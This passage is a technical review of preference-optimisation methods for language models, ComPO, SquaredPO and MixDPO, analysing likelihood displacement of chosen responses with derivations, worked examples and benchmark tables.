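*A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for turning such answers into a direction. Its aim was to minimise functions that nobody can evaluate. For example, a person wearing a powered exoskeleton cannot reliably put a number on their comfort, but can say which of two settings feels better.

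Let f be the hidden function and z a random direction of length one. For a small radius r, f(θ + rz) − f(θ) is approximately r⟨z, ∇f(θ)⟩. Learning whether f rose or fell therefore reveals the sign of ⟨z, ∇f(θ)⟩, which is one bit of information about where the gradient points. Many random directions together narrow down the gradient's direction, though not its length. With y_i = +1 if f rose along z_i and −1 if it fell, the estimate is the vector g that maximises

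Σ y_i ⟨z_i, g⟩, subject to ‖g‖ ≤ 1 and ‖g‖₁ ≤ √s.

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and the second constraint forces g to concentrate on roughly s of them. Each comparison carries little information, so in the worst case the number needed to minimise a function grows at least in proportion to its number of variables, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. If the gradient is concentrated on about s of its d entries, a number of comparisons proportional to s ln(2d/s) is enough.

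ComPO treats f as a hidden measure of how badly the model is aligned, and takes the oracle's answers as comparisons of f. One step of the basic algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw m random directions z_1, …, z_m over all the model's weights.
2. For each one, ask the oracle for y_i = C(θ, θ + rz_i).
3. Solve the constrained maximisation to get an estimate ĝ.
4. Change the weights by −ηĝ, where η is the step size.

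Because successes have the value −1, subtracting ĝ moves the weights towards the changes that succeeded and away from those that failed.

### The practical algorithm

Perturbing billions of weights and solving the maximisation over all of them is too expensive, so Chen and colleagues simplified the method:

- They perturb only the output layer, which holds the unembeddings, and freeze everything below it. In Mistral-7B, this layer has about 130 million weights.
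- They drop the sparsity constraint. The solution is then the sum Σ y_i z_i divided by its own length, and a running total is all that has to stay in memory.
- In place of the constraint, they set every entry of that vector below a threshold λ_g to zero.
- They skip the step unless more than 20% of the perturbations succeeded. If the share p is above this gate, they change the output weights by −γpĝ, where γ is a constant. Pairs with more successes thus get larger steps.

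For Mistral-7B they used 1,600 perturbations with a radius of 0.0005, and for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B 1,800 perturbations with a radius of 0.00075.

ComPO runs after ordinary preference training. Chen and colleagues first use the reference model to split the dataset by margin, then run DPO on the higher-margin pairs. ComPO continues training the resulting model on the low-margin pairs, though the experiments used only the first 100 of them. When they combined ComPO with SimPO, they skipped the split and started from published SimPO models. Most of the training therefore still uses a loss that allows displacement, and the ComPO stage has no step to restore probability that chosen responses lost earlier.

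The oracle tests each perturbation but not the final step, which is much longer. With γ = 0.1, one of two values that Chen and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B, and a success rate of 25%, the step before clipping has a length of 0.025, which is 33 times the radius of the perturbations. The oracle's results for tiny perturbations may not hold for a step this long, and Chen and colleagues found that very large steps made training unstable.

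### What the update does to one pair

Neither ComPO paper works out how the update affects the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The calculation below does this for a single preference pair, to first order and before clipping. Let g+ and g− be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the perturbed weights, and let φ be the angle between them.

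A small change in direction z succeeds if ⟨z, g+⟩ > 0 and ⟨z, g−⟩ < 0. Only the part of z that lies in the plane of the two gradients matters, and within that plane its direction is uniformly random. Put g+ at angle 0 and g− at angle φ. The first condition then requires an angle between −90° and 90°, and both conditions together leave the wedge from −90° to φ − 90°. The wedge has an opening angle of φ, so the success rate is

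p = φ / 2π, or φ/360 in degrees.

If the gradients of the two responses' likelihoods point in the same direction, every change that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely, so no change succeeds. If they point in opposite directions, half of all changes succeed.

To find the average successful direction, integrate the unit vector (cos t, sin t) over the wedge. The result is (1 − cos φ, −sin φ), which is exactly

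g+/‖g+‖ − g−/‖g−‖.

The failures don't alter this direction. All random directions together average to zero, so moving away from the failures amounts to moving towards the successes. A step of size ε along this vector changes the log-probabilities by

Δ ln π(y+|x) ≈ ε ‖g+‖ (1 − cos φ)

Δ ln π(y−|x) ≈ −ε ‖g−‖ (1 − cos φ).

To first order, then, the expected update never lowers the likelihood of the chosen response or raises that of the rejected one. It also points in the same direction as the norm-ratio correction that Yuan and colleagues suggested in 2024. The directions match because the oracle returns only the sign of each change, so the rejected gradient has the same influence whatever its length. Like that correction, ComPO therefore does little for pairs whose gradients are nearly parallel.

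The comparison with the exoskeleton is weak because nobody can compute a gradient there, whereas ComPO's oracle depends only on two log-probabilities whose gradients are known. For the output layer, these gradients take little compute, since each token contributes the product of its hidden embedding and the model's prediction error at that position. A developer could compute g+ and g− after a single pass over each response, scale both to length one and subtract them, without any perturbations.

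The estimate from perturbations is also very noisy. For perpendicular gradients in Mistral-7B's output layer, 1,600 perturbations give a vector whose cosine with the expected direction is about 0.002, so nearly all of the step's length is random movement unrelated to the preference. The step should still raise the chosen log-probability for the pair itself, because the expected rise is about 16 times its random variation.

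Clipping may not help much with this. In Mistral-7B, about 1% of the entries passed the threshold, close to the 1.2% expected if every entry were random. In Llama-3-8B, about 1% passed again, but random entries would have left about 7%. For Mistral at least, the surviving entries could mostly be ones that were large by chance.

### Which pairs pass the 20% gate

The success rate is the angle divided by 360°, so a 20% gate skips pairs whose gradients are less than 72° apart. The last column of the table relates this to displacement using the condition from 2024, under which a DPO step lowers the chosen response's likelihood if ‖g−‖/‖g+‖ exceeds 1/cos φ.

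| Cosine | Angle | Success rate | Gate | DPO lowers the chosen response if ‖g−‖/‖g+‖ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% | Skipped | 1.01 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 15% | Skipped | 1.7 |
| 0.31 | 72° | 20% | Limit | 3.2 |
| 0 | 90° | 25% | Passed | Never |
| −0.5 | 120° | 33% | Passed | Never |

In the running example, the chosen and rejected gradients have norms of 2 and 4 and a cosine of 0.6, and DPO lowers the chosen response's probability. ComPO's expected update would correct this, but the gate would skip the pair. On any pair that passes the gate, plain DPO would lower the chosen response's probability only if the rejected gradient were more than three times as long as the chosen one. The gate therefore tends to remove the pairs where ComPO's update would improve most on DPO's.

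Chen and colleagues justify the gate by saying that too few successes give too little information for a reliable estimate. This seems too cautious with 1,600 perturbations, because even at 53° the expected rise in the chosen log-probability is about six times its random variation.

This can be checked against the ComPO paper's counts of successful perturbations for ten low-margin pairs, each tested in eight runs. The mean count per pair ranged from 242 to 591. If each run used the 1,600 perturbations listed for Mistral-7B, the success rates were 15% to 37%, which implies angles of 54° to 133°. The calculation assumes that each pair has a fixed success rate, and the counts for each pair varied between runs by about as much as random sampling would produce under that assumption.

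Seven of the ten pairs had mean rates above 20%. The smallest implied angle among them is 78°, so a DPO step on the same weights would lower the chosen response's likelihood only if the rejected gradient were at least five times as long as the chosen one. For the three pairs below the gate, a rejected gradient 1.7 to 2.9 times as long would be enough. Ten pairs are a small sample, but the results are consistent with the concern that the gate drops the pairs most prone to displacement.

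Several rates exceed 25%, which requires an angle above 90°. Perturbing only the output layer makes such angles more likely. In Yuan and colleagues' proof for one-token responses, the hidden embedding h is fixed and probability is spread evenly over M tokens. The inner product of the two gradients is then −‖h‖²/M and each has a squared norm of ‖h‖²(M − 1)/M, so their cosine is −1/(M − 1), which is always negative. With three candidate tokens, the angle is 120° and a third of the perturbations would succeed. In longer responses, shared tokens make the gradients more similar, which would explain the rates below 25%.

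Freezing the lower layers also keeps the hidden embedding fixed. Razin and colleagues proved that a one-token chosen response cannot lose probability if this embedding doesn't change, so some of ComPO's protection against displacement could come from freezing these layers rather than from the oracle. DPO would have the same protection if it trained only the output layer. Freezing the layers also limits the check above, because the behavior of ordinary DPO depends on the angles between gradients across the whole model, which may differ from the angles between output-layer gradients.

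### Comparing averages over a mini-batch

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), the journal version, extends the oracle from one preference pair to a small batch. A perturbation now succeeds if, on average across the batch, the log-probabilities of the chosen responses rise and those of the rejected responses fall. With a batch of one pair, this is the same as the 2025 oracle.

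The first-order calculation still applies to a batch if g+ and g− are the batch's average gradients, but its guarantee is weaker. If a perturbation raises the log-likelihood of one chosen response by 3 and lowers that of another by 1, the average rises by 1. The perturbation can then count as a success even though displacement occurred in the second pair. Averaging can also move a batch to either side of the gate. It shrinks the gradient components specific to single pairs, so the angle between g+ and g− depends on whether the features shared by the chosen responses resemble those shared by the rejected ones.

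### The convergence theorem and its assumption

Both papers prove that the basic algorithm converges. Cai and colleagues had assumed that f is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, which is unrealistic for a language model. The ComPO theorem drops this condition and requires three things of the hidden function:

- f is smooth, so its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved.
- Its gradient is concentrated on about s weights, in the sense that ‖∇f‖₁ ≤ √s ‖∇f‖.
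- For any two settings of the weights, f(θ′) < f(θ) exactly when the oracle returns −1.

Let Δ be an upper bound on how far f starts above its lowest possible value. If the algorithm runs for T = 10ℓΔ/ε² steps, rounded up, with

m = c_m ( s ln(2d/s) + ln(2T/Λ) )

perturbations per step, then with a probability of at least 1 − Λ the gradient of f is shorter than ε at one of the steps or more. Here c_m is an unspecified constant. The number of comparisons depends only logarithmically on the number of weights, d. The result doesn't identify the step at which the gradient was short, and nobody can look for it because f is hidden. Chen and colleagues accordingly present the theorem as a theoretical benchmark. Their 2026 proof also drops an assumption from 2025, that wrong answers about the gradient's sign occur independently of the direction tested.

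The third condition is much stronger than it sounds. Consider three settings of the weights:

| Setting | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | −50 |
| B | −49 | −51 |
| C | −48 | −49 |

B is better than A on both log-probabilities, so f must be lower at B. Between A and C, both log-probabilities move in the same direction, so the oracle returns +1 whichever setting comes first. Neither value of f can then be lower, so f is equal at A and C. By the same reasoning, f is equal at B and C, and therefore at A and B, which contradicts the first comparison. No function f can satisfy the condition for a model that can reach three such settings.

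The success rates lead to the same conclusion. A smooth function decreases along half of all sufficiently small random steps wherever its gradient is nonzero. An oracle that agreed exactly with the function would therefore report success about half the time, but the measured rates were 15% to 37%. ComPO may still improve a pair, as the first-order calculation suggests, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

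The sparsity assumption is also doubtful. Even if c_m were 1, the 1,600 perturbations used for Mistral would be enough only if s were about 110 or less, but the gradient of a single token's log-probability usually spreads over thousands of output weights, one for each entry of the hidden embedding. The practical algorithm also skips the constrained maximisation that the proof relies on.

### Online ComPO

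The offline method sees only responses from a fixed dataset, so it has no measure of how the model's own answers are changing. The 2026 paper adds one. Online ComPO still takes its directions from the labelled pairs, but it also lets the model generate answers to separate prompts. These answers need no labels. They serve to estimate the reverse KL divergence from the reference model, the average of

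ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

over responses y that the current model writes. The average is large when the model often writes things that the reference model would rarely write.

In the basic online algorithm, each ComPO step produces only a candidate. If the candidate's divergence is at most a limit τ, the algorithm accepts it, and otherwise the weights stay as they were. A second theorem states that every model along the way then remains within the limit, which follows directly from the rule. It also bounds how far a model falls short of the best one within the limit, where "best" means the highest true reward minus β times the divergence:

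shortfall ≤ C_τ √err.

The term err is the average squared difference between the true reward gap and the implicit reward gap for two responses drawn from the reference model. C_τ is a coverage constant: no model within the limit may make any response more than C_τ times as likely as the reference model does.

For language models, this constant is enormous. If τ = 1 and a response has a log-probability of −200 under the reference model, another model could give it a probability of 0.005, take that probability proportionally from all other responses, and still have a divergence of only 0.97. The response would then be more than 10^84 times as likely. Chen and colleagues note that the divergence limit does not guarantee coverage, which is a separate assumption. The bound also applies to every model within the limit, including one that never trained, and the theorem does not show that ComPO's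 steps reduce err.

The practical online algorithm replaces the hard limit with a gradual brake. It averages the log-ratio per token over a batch of generated answers, which gives a statistic d̂, and sets the step constant to

γ_t = γ / ( 1 + ρ max( 0, d̂ − τ_p ) ),

where ρ sets the strength of the brake and τ_p is the level at which it starts. With ρ = 10, for example, an excess of 0.1 halves the step. The brake changes neither the direction nor the labels. It responds to answers the model actually writes, so it can slow a shift of probability to responses that the reference model finds very unlikely. It doesn't check whether the chosen responses keep their probability.

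The algorithm can also replay earlier batches. Training is divided into blocks (50 steps each in the experiments), and the algorithm records which batches pass the gate in each block. At each step of the next block, it revisits a random one of these batches with a set probability, using new perturbations. By the first-order calculation, replay therefore gives extra training to batches whose average gradients are more than 72° apart, where DPO is least likely to lower the likelihood of the chosen responses.

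Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover this practical version. The per-token average differs from the divergence in the theorem and can be negative. The brake also measures the current model instead of the candidate, and it never rejects a step, so nothing keeps the model within a fixed limit. They call these choices heuristics.

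## February 2026: changing the divergence penalty with SquaredPO

SquaredPO returns to a single loss that developers minimise in the ordinary way. It keeps DPO's derivation but replaces the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) argue in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that DPO's usual penalty makes displacement likely, and that a better penalty can limit it without adding a loss term or a setting to tune.

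### How the penalty determines the reward

Let t be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so that t = 1 means a response is as likely as under the reference model. In this notation, the f-divergence that f-DPO uses as its penalty is

D_f = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(t_y), with f(1) = 0.

The RLHF problem is to find the probabilities that maximise the average reward minus β D_f. Moving a small amount of probability δ to a response changes this objective by δ(r − β f′(t)), where f′ is the slope of f. At the best solution, no such move between two responses brings a gain, so r − β f′(t) must have the same value for both. For a preference pair, this means

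r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) = β f′(t+) − β f′(t−),

where t+ and t− are the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Inserting this difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss −ln σ( β f′(t+) − β f′(t−) ). DPO's reverse KL divergence corresponds to f(t) = t ln t, whose slope is ln t + 1. The ones cancel, which leaves the DPO loss.

### When a penalty gives a usable loss

The argument fails if the best solution gives a response zero probability, because that response then has no probability to move elsewhere and the equality need not hold. The conditions that Wang and colleagues placed on f rule this case out, but Pipano and colleagues proved that one of them, convexity, is unnecessary. When f′(t) has a limit as t approaches zero, the derivation works if and only if that limit is minus infinity. They call such functions DPO-inducing.

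If the slope of f at zero is infinitely steep, giving a tiny probability to a response that had none always reduces the penalty more than it can reduce the expected reward. With a finite slope, a large enough reward for another response makes zero probability optimal. The chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, doesn't prevent this because its slope at zero is −1.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) wanted to use the chi-squared divergence to counter over-optimisation, in which a model's real quality declines as training moves it away from responses the data covers. Under a KL penalty, the highest ratio t at the best solution can grow exponentially with the range of rewards divided by β, while under chi-squared it grows only linearly. They made the chi-squared penalty usable by adding the KL divergence to it, which gives a slope of t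 + ln t. The resulting method, χPO, is one of the two baselines for SquaredPO.

### Why the position of the minimum could matter

All four researchers behind SquaredPO had worked on the problem before. In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) traced displacement to the DPO loss setting one condition for two probabilities, so both can fall while the loss improves, as in the three-category example. C-3DPO adds a second condition through an extra loss term. In one version, this term is λ(ln t+ + ln t−)², which penalises moving both probabilities in the same direction.

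Pipano and colleagues look for the second condition in f itself. DPO's derivation penalises changes to all possible responses, but the loss contains only the responses in the dataset. They consider a second problem in which the penalty applies only to dataset responses and all others can change freely. The equation for y+ and y− is unchanged, so this problem leads to the same loss. So we can't tell from a low loss which of the two problems the model has solved.

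In the second problem, the outcome depends on c, the ratio at which f is lowest:

1. Suppose a dataset response has a ratio above c.
2. Assume that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This is very likely, since a dataset usually contains two responses per prompt out of an enormous number of possible ones.
3. Move probability from the first response to the second until the first has a ratio of exactly c. The average reward does not fall.
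4. The penalty on the first response shrinks, because f is lowest at c, and the second response carries no penalty.
5. The original solution was therefore not the best one. At the best solution, every dataset response has a ratio of c or less, including the chosen one.

This proof requires c to be between 0 and 1. For the KL divergence, the slope ln t + 1 is zero at t = 1/e, so c is about 0.37, and the chosen and rejected responses would both lose at least 63% of their probability. For χPO, c is about 0.57. Pipano and colleagues call f displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above. SquaredPO uses f(t) = (ln t)²/2, which has its minimum at 1 and is also DPO-inducing.

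The table applies this to the earlier example with three categories of answers. β is 1, the rejected response has a reward of 0, and all others have a reward of 1.

| Solution | Chosen | Rejected | Others | Method's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| KL penalty on all responses | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.313 |
| KL penalty on dataset responses only | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.313 |
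| SquaredPO penalty on dataset responses only | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.313 |

The DPO loss is the same in the second and third rows, although the chosen response gains probability in one and loses most of it in the other. With SquaredPO's penalty, the chosen response keeps its probability even when the penalty applies only to responses in the dataset.

### Two weaknesses of the condition

A minimum at 1 removes one reason for the chosen response's probability to fall, but others remain. The result for c = 1 shows only that a dataset response ends at or below its reference probability. If a response outside the dataset has a higher reward than the chosen one, the chosen response's probability still falls. With β = 1 and a difference in reward of 1, it drops to 57% of its reference value with SquaredPO's penalty and to 14% with KL. With β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, it drops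 to 3.4% of its reference value with SquaredPO's penalty and to about 10^−44 times that value with KL. The fall with SquaredPO's penalty is far smaller, but it is still displacement. Pipano and colleagues say they proved that the condition is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

Even the claim that the condition is necessary is questionable, because the position of the minimum depends on how f is written. Adding a(t − 1) to f, for any constant a, leaves the divergence unchanged, since t averages to 1 over the reference model's responses. It also leaves the loss unchanged, because the slope shifts by a and the shift cancels in the difference. For example, t ln t − t + 1 gives the same KL divergence and DPO loss as t ln t, but its minimum is at 1, so whether standard DPO meets the condition depends on which form is used. SquaredPO can fail the condition too, because (ln t)²/2 + t − 1 gives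 the same SquaredPO loss and has its minimum at 0.57.

Rewriting f does change the second problem, where the penalty covers only some of the responses. The proof about that problem is correct, but each loss corresponds to many versions of the problem, each with a different bound on the chosen response. The theory does not establish which version, if any, describes the result of training. Any difference between DPO and SquaredPO in practice must therefore come from the losses themselves.

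### SquaredPO's loss and gradient weights

The slope of (ln t)²/2 is ln t / t, so the loss for one pair is

L_SquaredPO = −ln σ( β ln t+ / t+ − β ln t− / t− ).

Pipano and colleagues describe SquaredPO as DPO with an adaptive β, because it multiplies each response's log-ratio, ln t, by β/t instead of β. When the chosen response loses probability, t falls and the effective β rises. They expect this stronger regularisation to counteract the loss of probability.

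The rejected response's effective β rises in the same way. Differentiating the loss gives the chosen and rejected weights:

d_w = s β (1 − ln t+) / t+ and d_l = s β (1 − ln t−) / t−,

where s is σ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. At the start of training both ratios are 1, and the weights equal DPO's exactly. The next table shows what happens as the rejected response falls while the chosen one stays at its reference probability. It uses β = 0.01 and gives the chosen weight followed by the rejected weight, both divided by β.

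| Rejected log-ratio | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 2.7 |
| −3 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.35 / 28 |
| −5 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.0006 / 0.53 |
| −6 | 0.49 / 0.49 | both below 0.000001 |

At first, SquaredPO pushes the rejected response down much harder than it pushes the chosen one up. According to the one-step formula, this makes displacement more likely. SquaredPO almost stops pushing once the rejected log-probability has fallen by five or six, whereas DPO with the same β would keep pushing until the margin had grown by several hundred. The adaptive β favours the chosen response only when that response has fallen further below its reference probability than the rejected one has.

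SquaredPO also provides little incentive to raise the probability of the chosen response. Its implicit reward peaks at t = e, where the log-probability is 1 above its reference value, and declines beyond that. Because a rise of 1 is tiny for a long response, nearly all the reduction in the loss must come from making the rejected response less likely.

SquaredPO's loss does not itself penalise displacement. In the three-category example from the start, with β = 1, the DPO loss was 0.288 for both the intended model (chosen 0.60, rejected 0.15) and the displaced one (0.20 and 0.05). The SquaredPO loss is 0.175 for the intended model and 0.0001 for the displaced one, so it favours displacement here.

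SquaredPO can still lead to less displacement because it reaches a low loss after only small changes. For the earlier pair, whose gradients have norms of 2 and 4 and a cosine of 0.6, the table shows how far both log-probabilities fall before the loss reaches 0.049. It assumes that these values stay fixed while the model trains on this pair alone.

| Loss | Fall of the chosen response | Fall of the rejected response |
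|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 23 | 323 |
| SquaredPO, β = 0.01 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| DPO, β = 0.76 | 0.3 | 4.3 |

The chosen response's likelihood falls much less under SquaredPO than under DPO with the same β. But DPO with a larger β lowers the rejected response's likelihood as much as SquaredPO does, while lowering the chosen response's likelihood less. In this example, SquaredPO's advantage comes from stopping earlier in pushing the two responses apart, and a stronger ordinary penalty does the same.

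### What happened to the chosen responses

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs with each loss. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. They used standard DPO values for the learning rate and β and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

They then compared the log-probabilities of all 92,900 chosen training responses with their reference values. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO and without the most extreme falls. The gap between the methods widened with more epochs. This is direct evidence that SquaredPO reduces displacement, though only on pairs the model had trained on. The experiments do not include the rejected responses' log-probabilities, which would show whether the push stops as early as the weights suggest.

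The SquaredPO paper also describes training Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on UltraFeedback. For both models, it counts how many of the chosen responses that had become less likely in the first epoch continued to become less likely afterward.

| Kept falling through | Llama, DPO | Llama, SquaredPO | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 2 | 99.99% | 10.91% | 93.72% | 25.56% |
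| Epoch 3 | 99.74% | 9.38% | 39.99% | 6.24% |
| Epoch 4 | 99.63% | 4.21% | 35.57% | 1.64% |

The near-universal decline under DPO occurred only in the Llama run; most of Qwen's chosen responses recovered at least once. SquaredPO reduced the share that never recovered in both settings. These percentages reflect only the direction of each change, so a response that lost most of its probability and then regained a little counts as having recovered. Pipano and colleagues attribute the recoveries to the adaptive β. Recoveries would also be common if most pairs had nearly stopped contributing to training after the first epoch, because the responses' probabilities would then shift slightly in either direction.

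### Longer training and benchmark scores

To test for over-optimisation, the researchers had each model summarise 512 Reddit posts held out from training. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the untrained Llama model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% ± 0.7 | 51.2% ± 0.8 | 51.8% ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6% ± 1.1 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 45.0% ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0% ± 0.7 | 48.3% ± 1.1 | 34.7% ± 1.3 |

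DPO's answers got much worse with longer training, while SquaredPO's did not. In direct comparisons, SquaredPO also beat DPO by a statistically significant margin after two and four epochs. But SquaredPO's win rate against the untrained model never exceeded 51%, where 50% means no improvement, so the results don't show that the training was useful. The best result in the table is DPO's after one epoch, although its lead is within the margin of error.

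The three methods were also nearly identical on general benchmarks after one epoch. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SquaredPO | 29.2% ± 0.4 | 24.5% ± 0.3 | 7.924 |
| χPO | 29.3% ± 0.6 | 24.3% ± 0.4 | 7.900 |
| DPO | 29.6% ± 0.4 | 24.8% ± 0.4 | 7.925 |

SquaredPO scored slightly higher than DPO on MT-Bench's coding questions and lower on its science and engineering questions. The scores support the claim that SquaredPO is competitive with DPO after one epoch. They do not cover the later epochs, when DPO's summaries deteriorated, so it is unclear whether SquaredPO would also preserve general abilities better than DPO.

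### Optimal solutions and gradient steps

The condition on f concerns the best possible solution, and Pipano and colleagues list not accounting for training dynamics as a limitation. Evidence from 2024 suggests that the dynamics matter more. When Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score, the same DPO loss caused severe displacement on some subsets of a dataset and none on others. Since f was t ln t each time, the position of its minimum cannot explain the difference.

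SquaredPO also leaves the harmful update in place, although it limits the damage by ending the push sooner. Its weights equal DPO's when training begins, so its first update is the same, and any pair that makes DPO lower the chosen response has the same effect under SquaredPO. In later steps, SquaredPO changes the weights on the two responses' gradients but not the gradients' directions. The weights depend on how far each response's likelihood has moved, not on how similar the responses are. If the rejected response has fallen further, as usually happens, the chosen response's weight shrinks relative to the rejected one's.

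Two comparisons would show whether the new penalty does more than that. One is DPO with a larger β, since all the losses in the main experiments used 0.01, and 0.1 is also common for DPO. The other is training on pairs with high CHES scores, such as Razin and colleagues' pairs in which both responses are refusals. With those pairs, even a small fall in the chosen response's probability could move the model towards unsafe answers. TL;DR summaries cannot test this, because a summary that gains probability when the chosen one loses it may be just as good.

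## Early 2026: changing the training procedure instead of the loss

Two methods from early 2026 keep the DPO loss for most or all of the data but change the training procedure. MixDPO, from February, trains on the easiest pairs first and switches to supervised fine-tuning for the hardest ones. Logits-SAM, from March, computes each gradient at slightly altered weights.

### MixDPO: a use for the pairs that others discard

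Pang and colleagues designed MixDPO as an alternative to filtering. They agree that difficult pairs do harm under a preference loss, but they think the chosen responses in those pairs are still worth imitating. ComPO also kept difficult pairs, which it identified by log-probability. MixDPO uses the ratings that come with the dataset. An AI model has scored every response in UltraFeedback, and the difficulty of a pair depends on the gap between its two scores. (Pang and colleagues call this gap a margin too, but it has nothing to do with log-probabilities.)

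About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a rating gap below 1, and the hardest pairs are ties. In one tie, both responses scored 8.0 and the only difference is that one uses "into" and the other "to", so neither is better by rating.

To see whether difficulty matters, Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels. The easier the pairs, the better the model's answers were. They then built the following procedure:

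1. Sort all pairs by rating gap, with the largest gap first.
2. Run DPO in that order on the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5.
3. Run supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset.

Only the third step is new. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier method, Curriculum-DPO, that already ordered pairs this way, by how easily one can tell the two responses apart.

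### Which pairs get the gentler treatment

The third step sets the rejected weight to zero, so nothing pushes the chosen response's log-probability down. In the running example, where the gradient norms are 2 and 4 and the cosine is 0.6, a small step of supervised fine-tuning raises the chosen log-probability by 4 units and the rejected one by 4.8. The larger gain for the rejected response does no harm if the two responses are equally good.

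MixDPO uses plain DPO on all other pairs, which can include those whose gradients overlap most. Pal and colleagues had traced displacement to pairs of near-identical mathematics solutions. The two solutions in such a pair should get very different ratings, so MixDPO would treat the pair as easy and train on it early. Two unrelated answers with equal ratings go to supervised fine-tuning, even though DPO might not have lowered the chosen answer's likelihood.

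An appendix check suggests that this mismatch is common. Pang and colleagues used a general-purpose text-embedding model to measure the distance between the two responses in each pair. Responses tended to be closer together in pairs with larger rating gaps. The researchers found this counterintuitive and suspected the embedding model. If the measurement is right, the small-gap pairs that MixDPO moves to supervised fine-tuning are on average less alike than those it leaves to DPO.

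Another MixDPO run used embedding distance as the measure of difficulty, which comes closer to targeting similar responses. Its length-controlled win rate was 8.8%, slightly below plain DPO's 9.4%. But that run used a learning rate ten times lower than the main run's, so the comparison is weak evidence about which measure is better.

### MixDPO's results

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both already fine-tuned on chat data. GPT-4.1 judged all the answers, so the scores are not comparable with those in earlier sections. SelectiveDPO, a 2025 method, also trains from easy to hard but drops the hardest pairs.

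| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| Llama, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama, SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| Llama, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral, before | 2.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 4.53 |
| Mistral, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
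| Mistral, SelectiveDPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
| Mistral, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

Pang and colleagues claim consistent gains on all three benchmarks, but on Arena-Hard MixDPO scored almost four points below DPO with Llama and matched it with Mistral. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are larger than the reported standard errors, which are mostly around one point. They also appeared with a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B (3.5% against 2.4%), and with a smaller dataset, Argilla-7k (9.2% against 2.9%).

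Part of the lead could come from tuning, because Pang and colleagues tried several learning rates for MixDPO and kept the best, while most of the competing models in the main comparison were ones Meng and colleagues had released with SimPO. The raw win rate on Llama may also be misleading. It is more than 20 points above the length-controlled rate, so the answers were probably very long.

Mathematics is a better test of whether displacement does harm. On GSM8K, DPO lowered Mistral's accuracy from 38.5% to 30.5% and SelectiveDPO lowered it to 28.5%, but MixDPO left it at 38.5%. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. With a sample that size, a gap of eight points would be less than two standard errors.

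### What the ablations isolate

MixDPO changes both the order of the training pairs and the objective used on the difficult ones. To separate these effects, Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with the same first stage of sorted DPO, then either continued DPO on the difficult pairs, discarded those pairs, or used supervised fine-tuning on their chosen responses. Sorting alone improved on random order. Supervised fine-tuning gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than discarding the difficult pairs, but almost the same raw win rate. This is the best evidence against filtering, though a simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning stage makes answers shorter. Pang and colleagues themselves credit that stage with countering overlong responses.

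The benefit of sorting may depend on the criterion. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) ordered prompts from easy to hard when training a Tulu model and found no gain over random order. That experiment sorted by prompt difficulty, which can be high even when one response is obviously better.

The amount of supervised fine-tuning matters. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, which moved 18,653 pairs to the last stage, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, with 30,653 pairs, it was 3.8%, about where the model had started. Supervised fine-tuning on all of UltraFeedback's chosen responses, without DPO, gave a win rate of 0.3%. So training the model to imitate the chosen responses in bulk works poorly, and it's unclear why those from the hardest pairs should be an exception.

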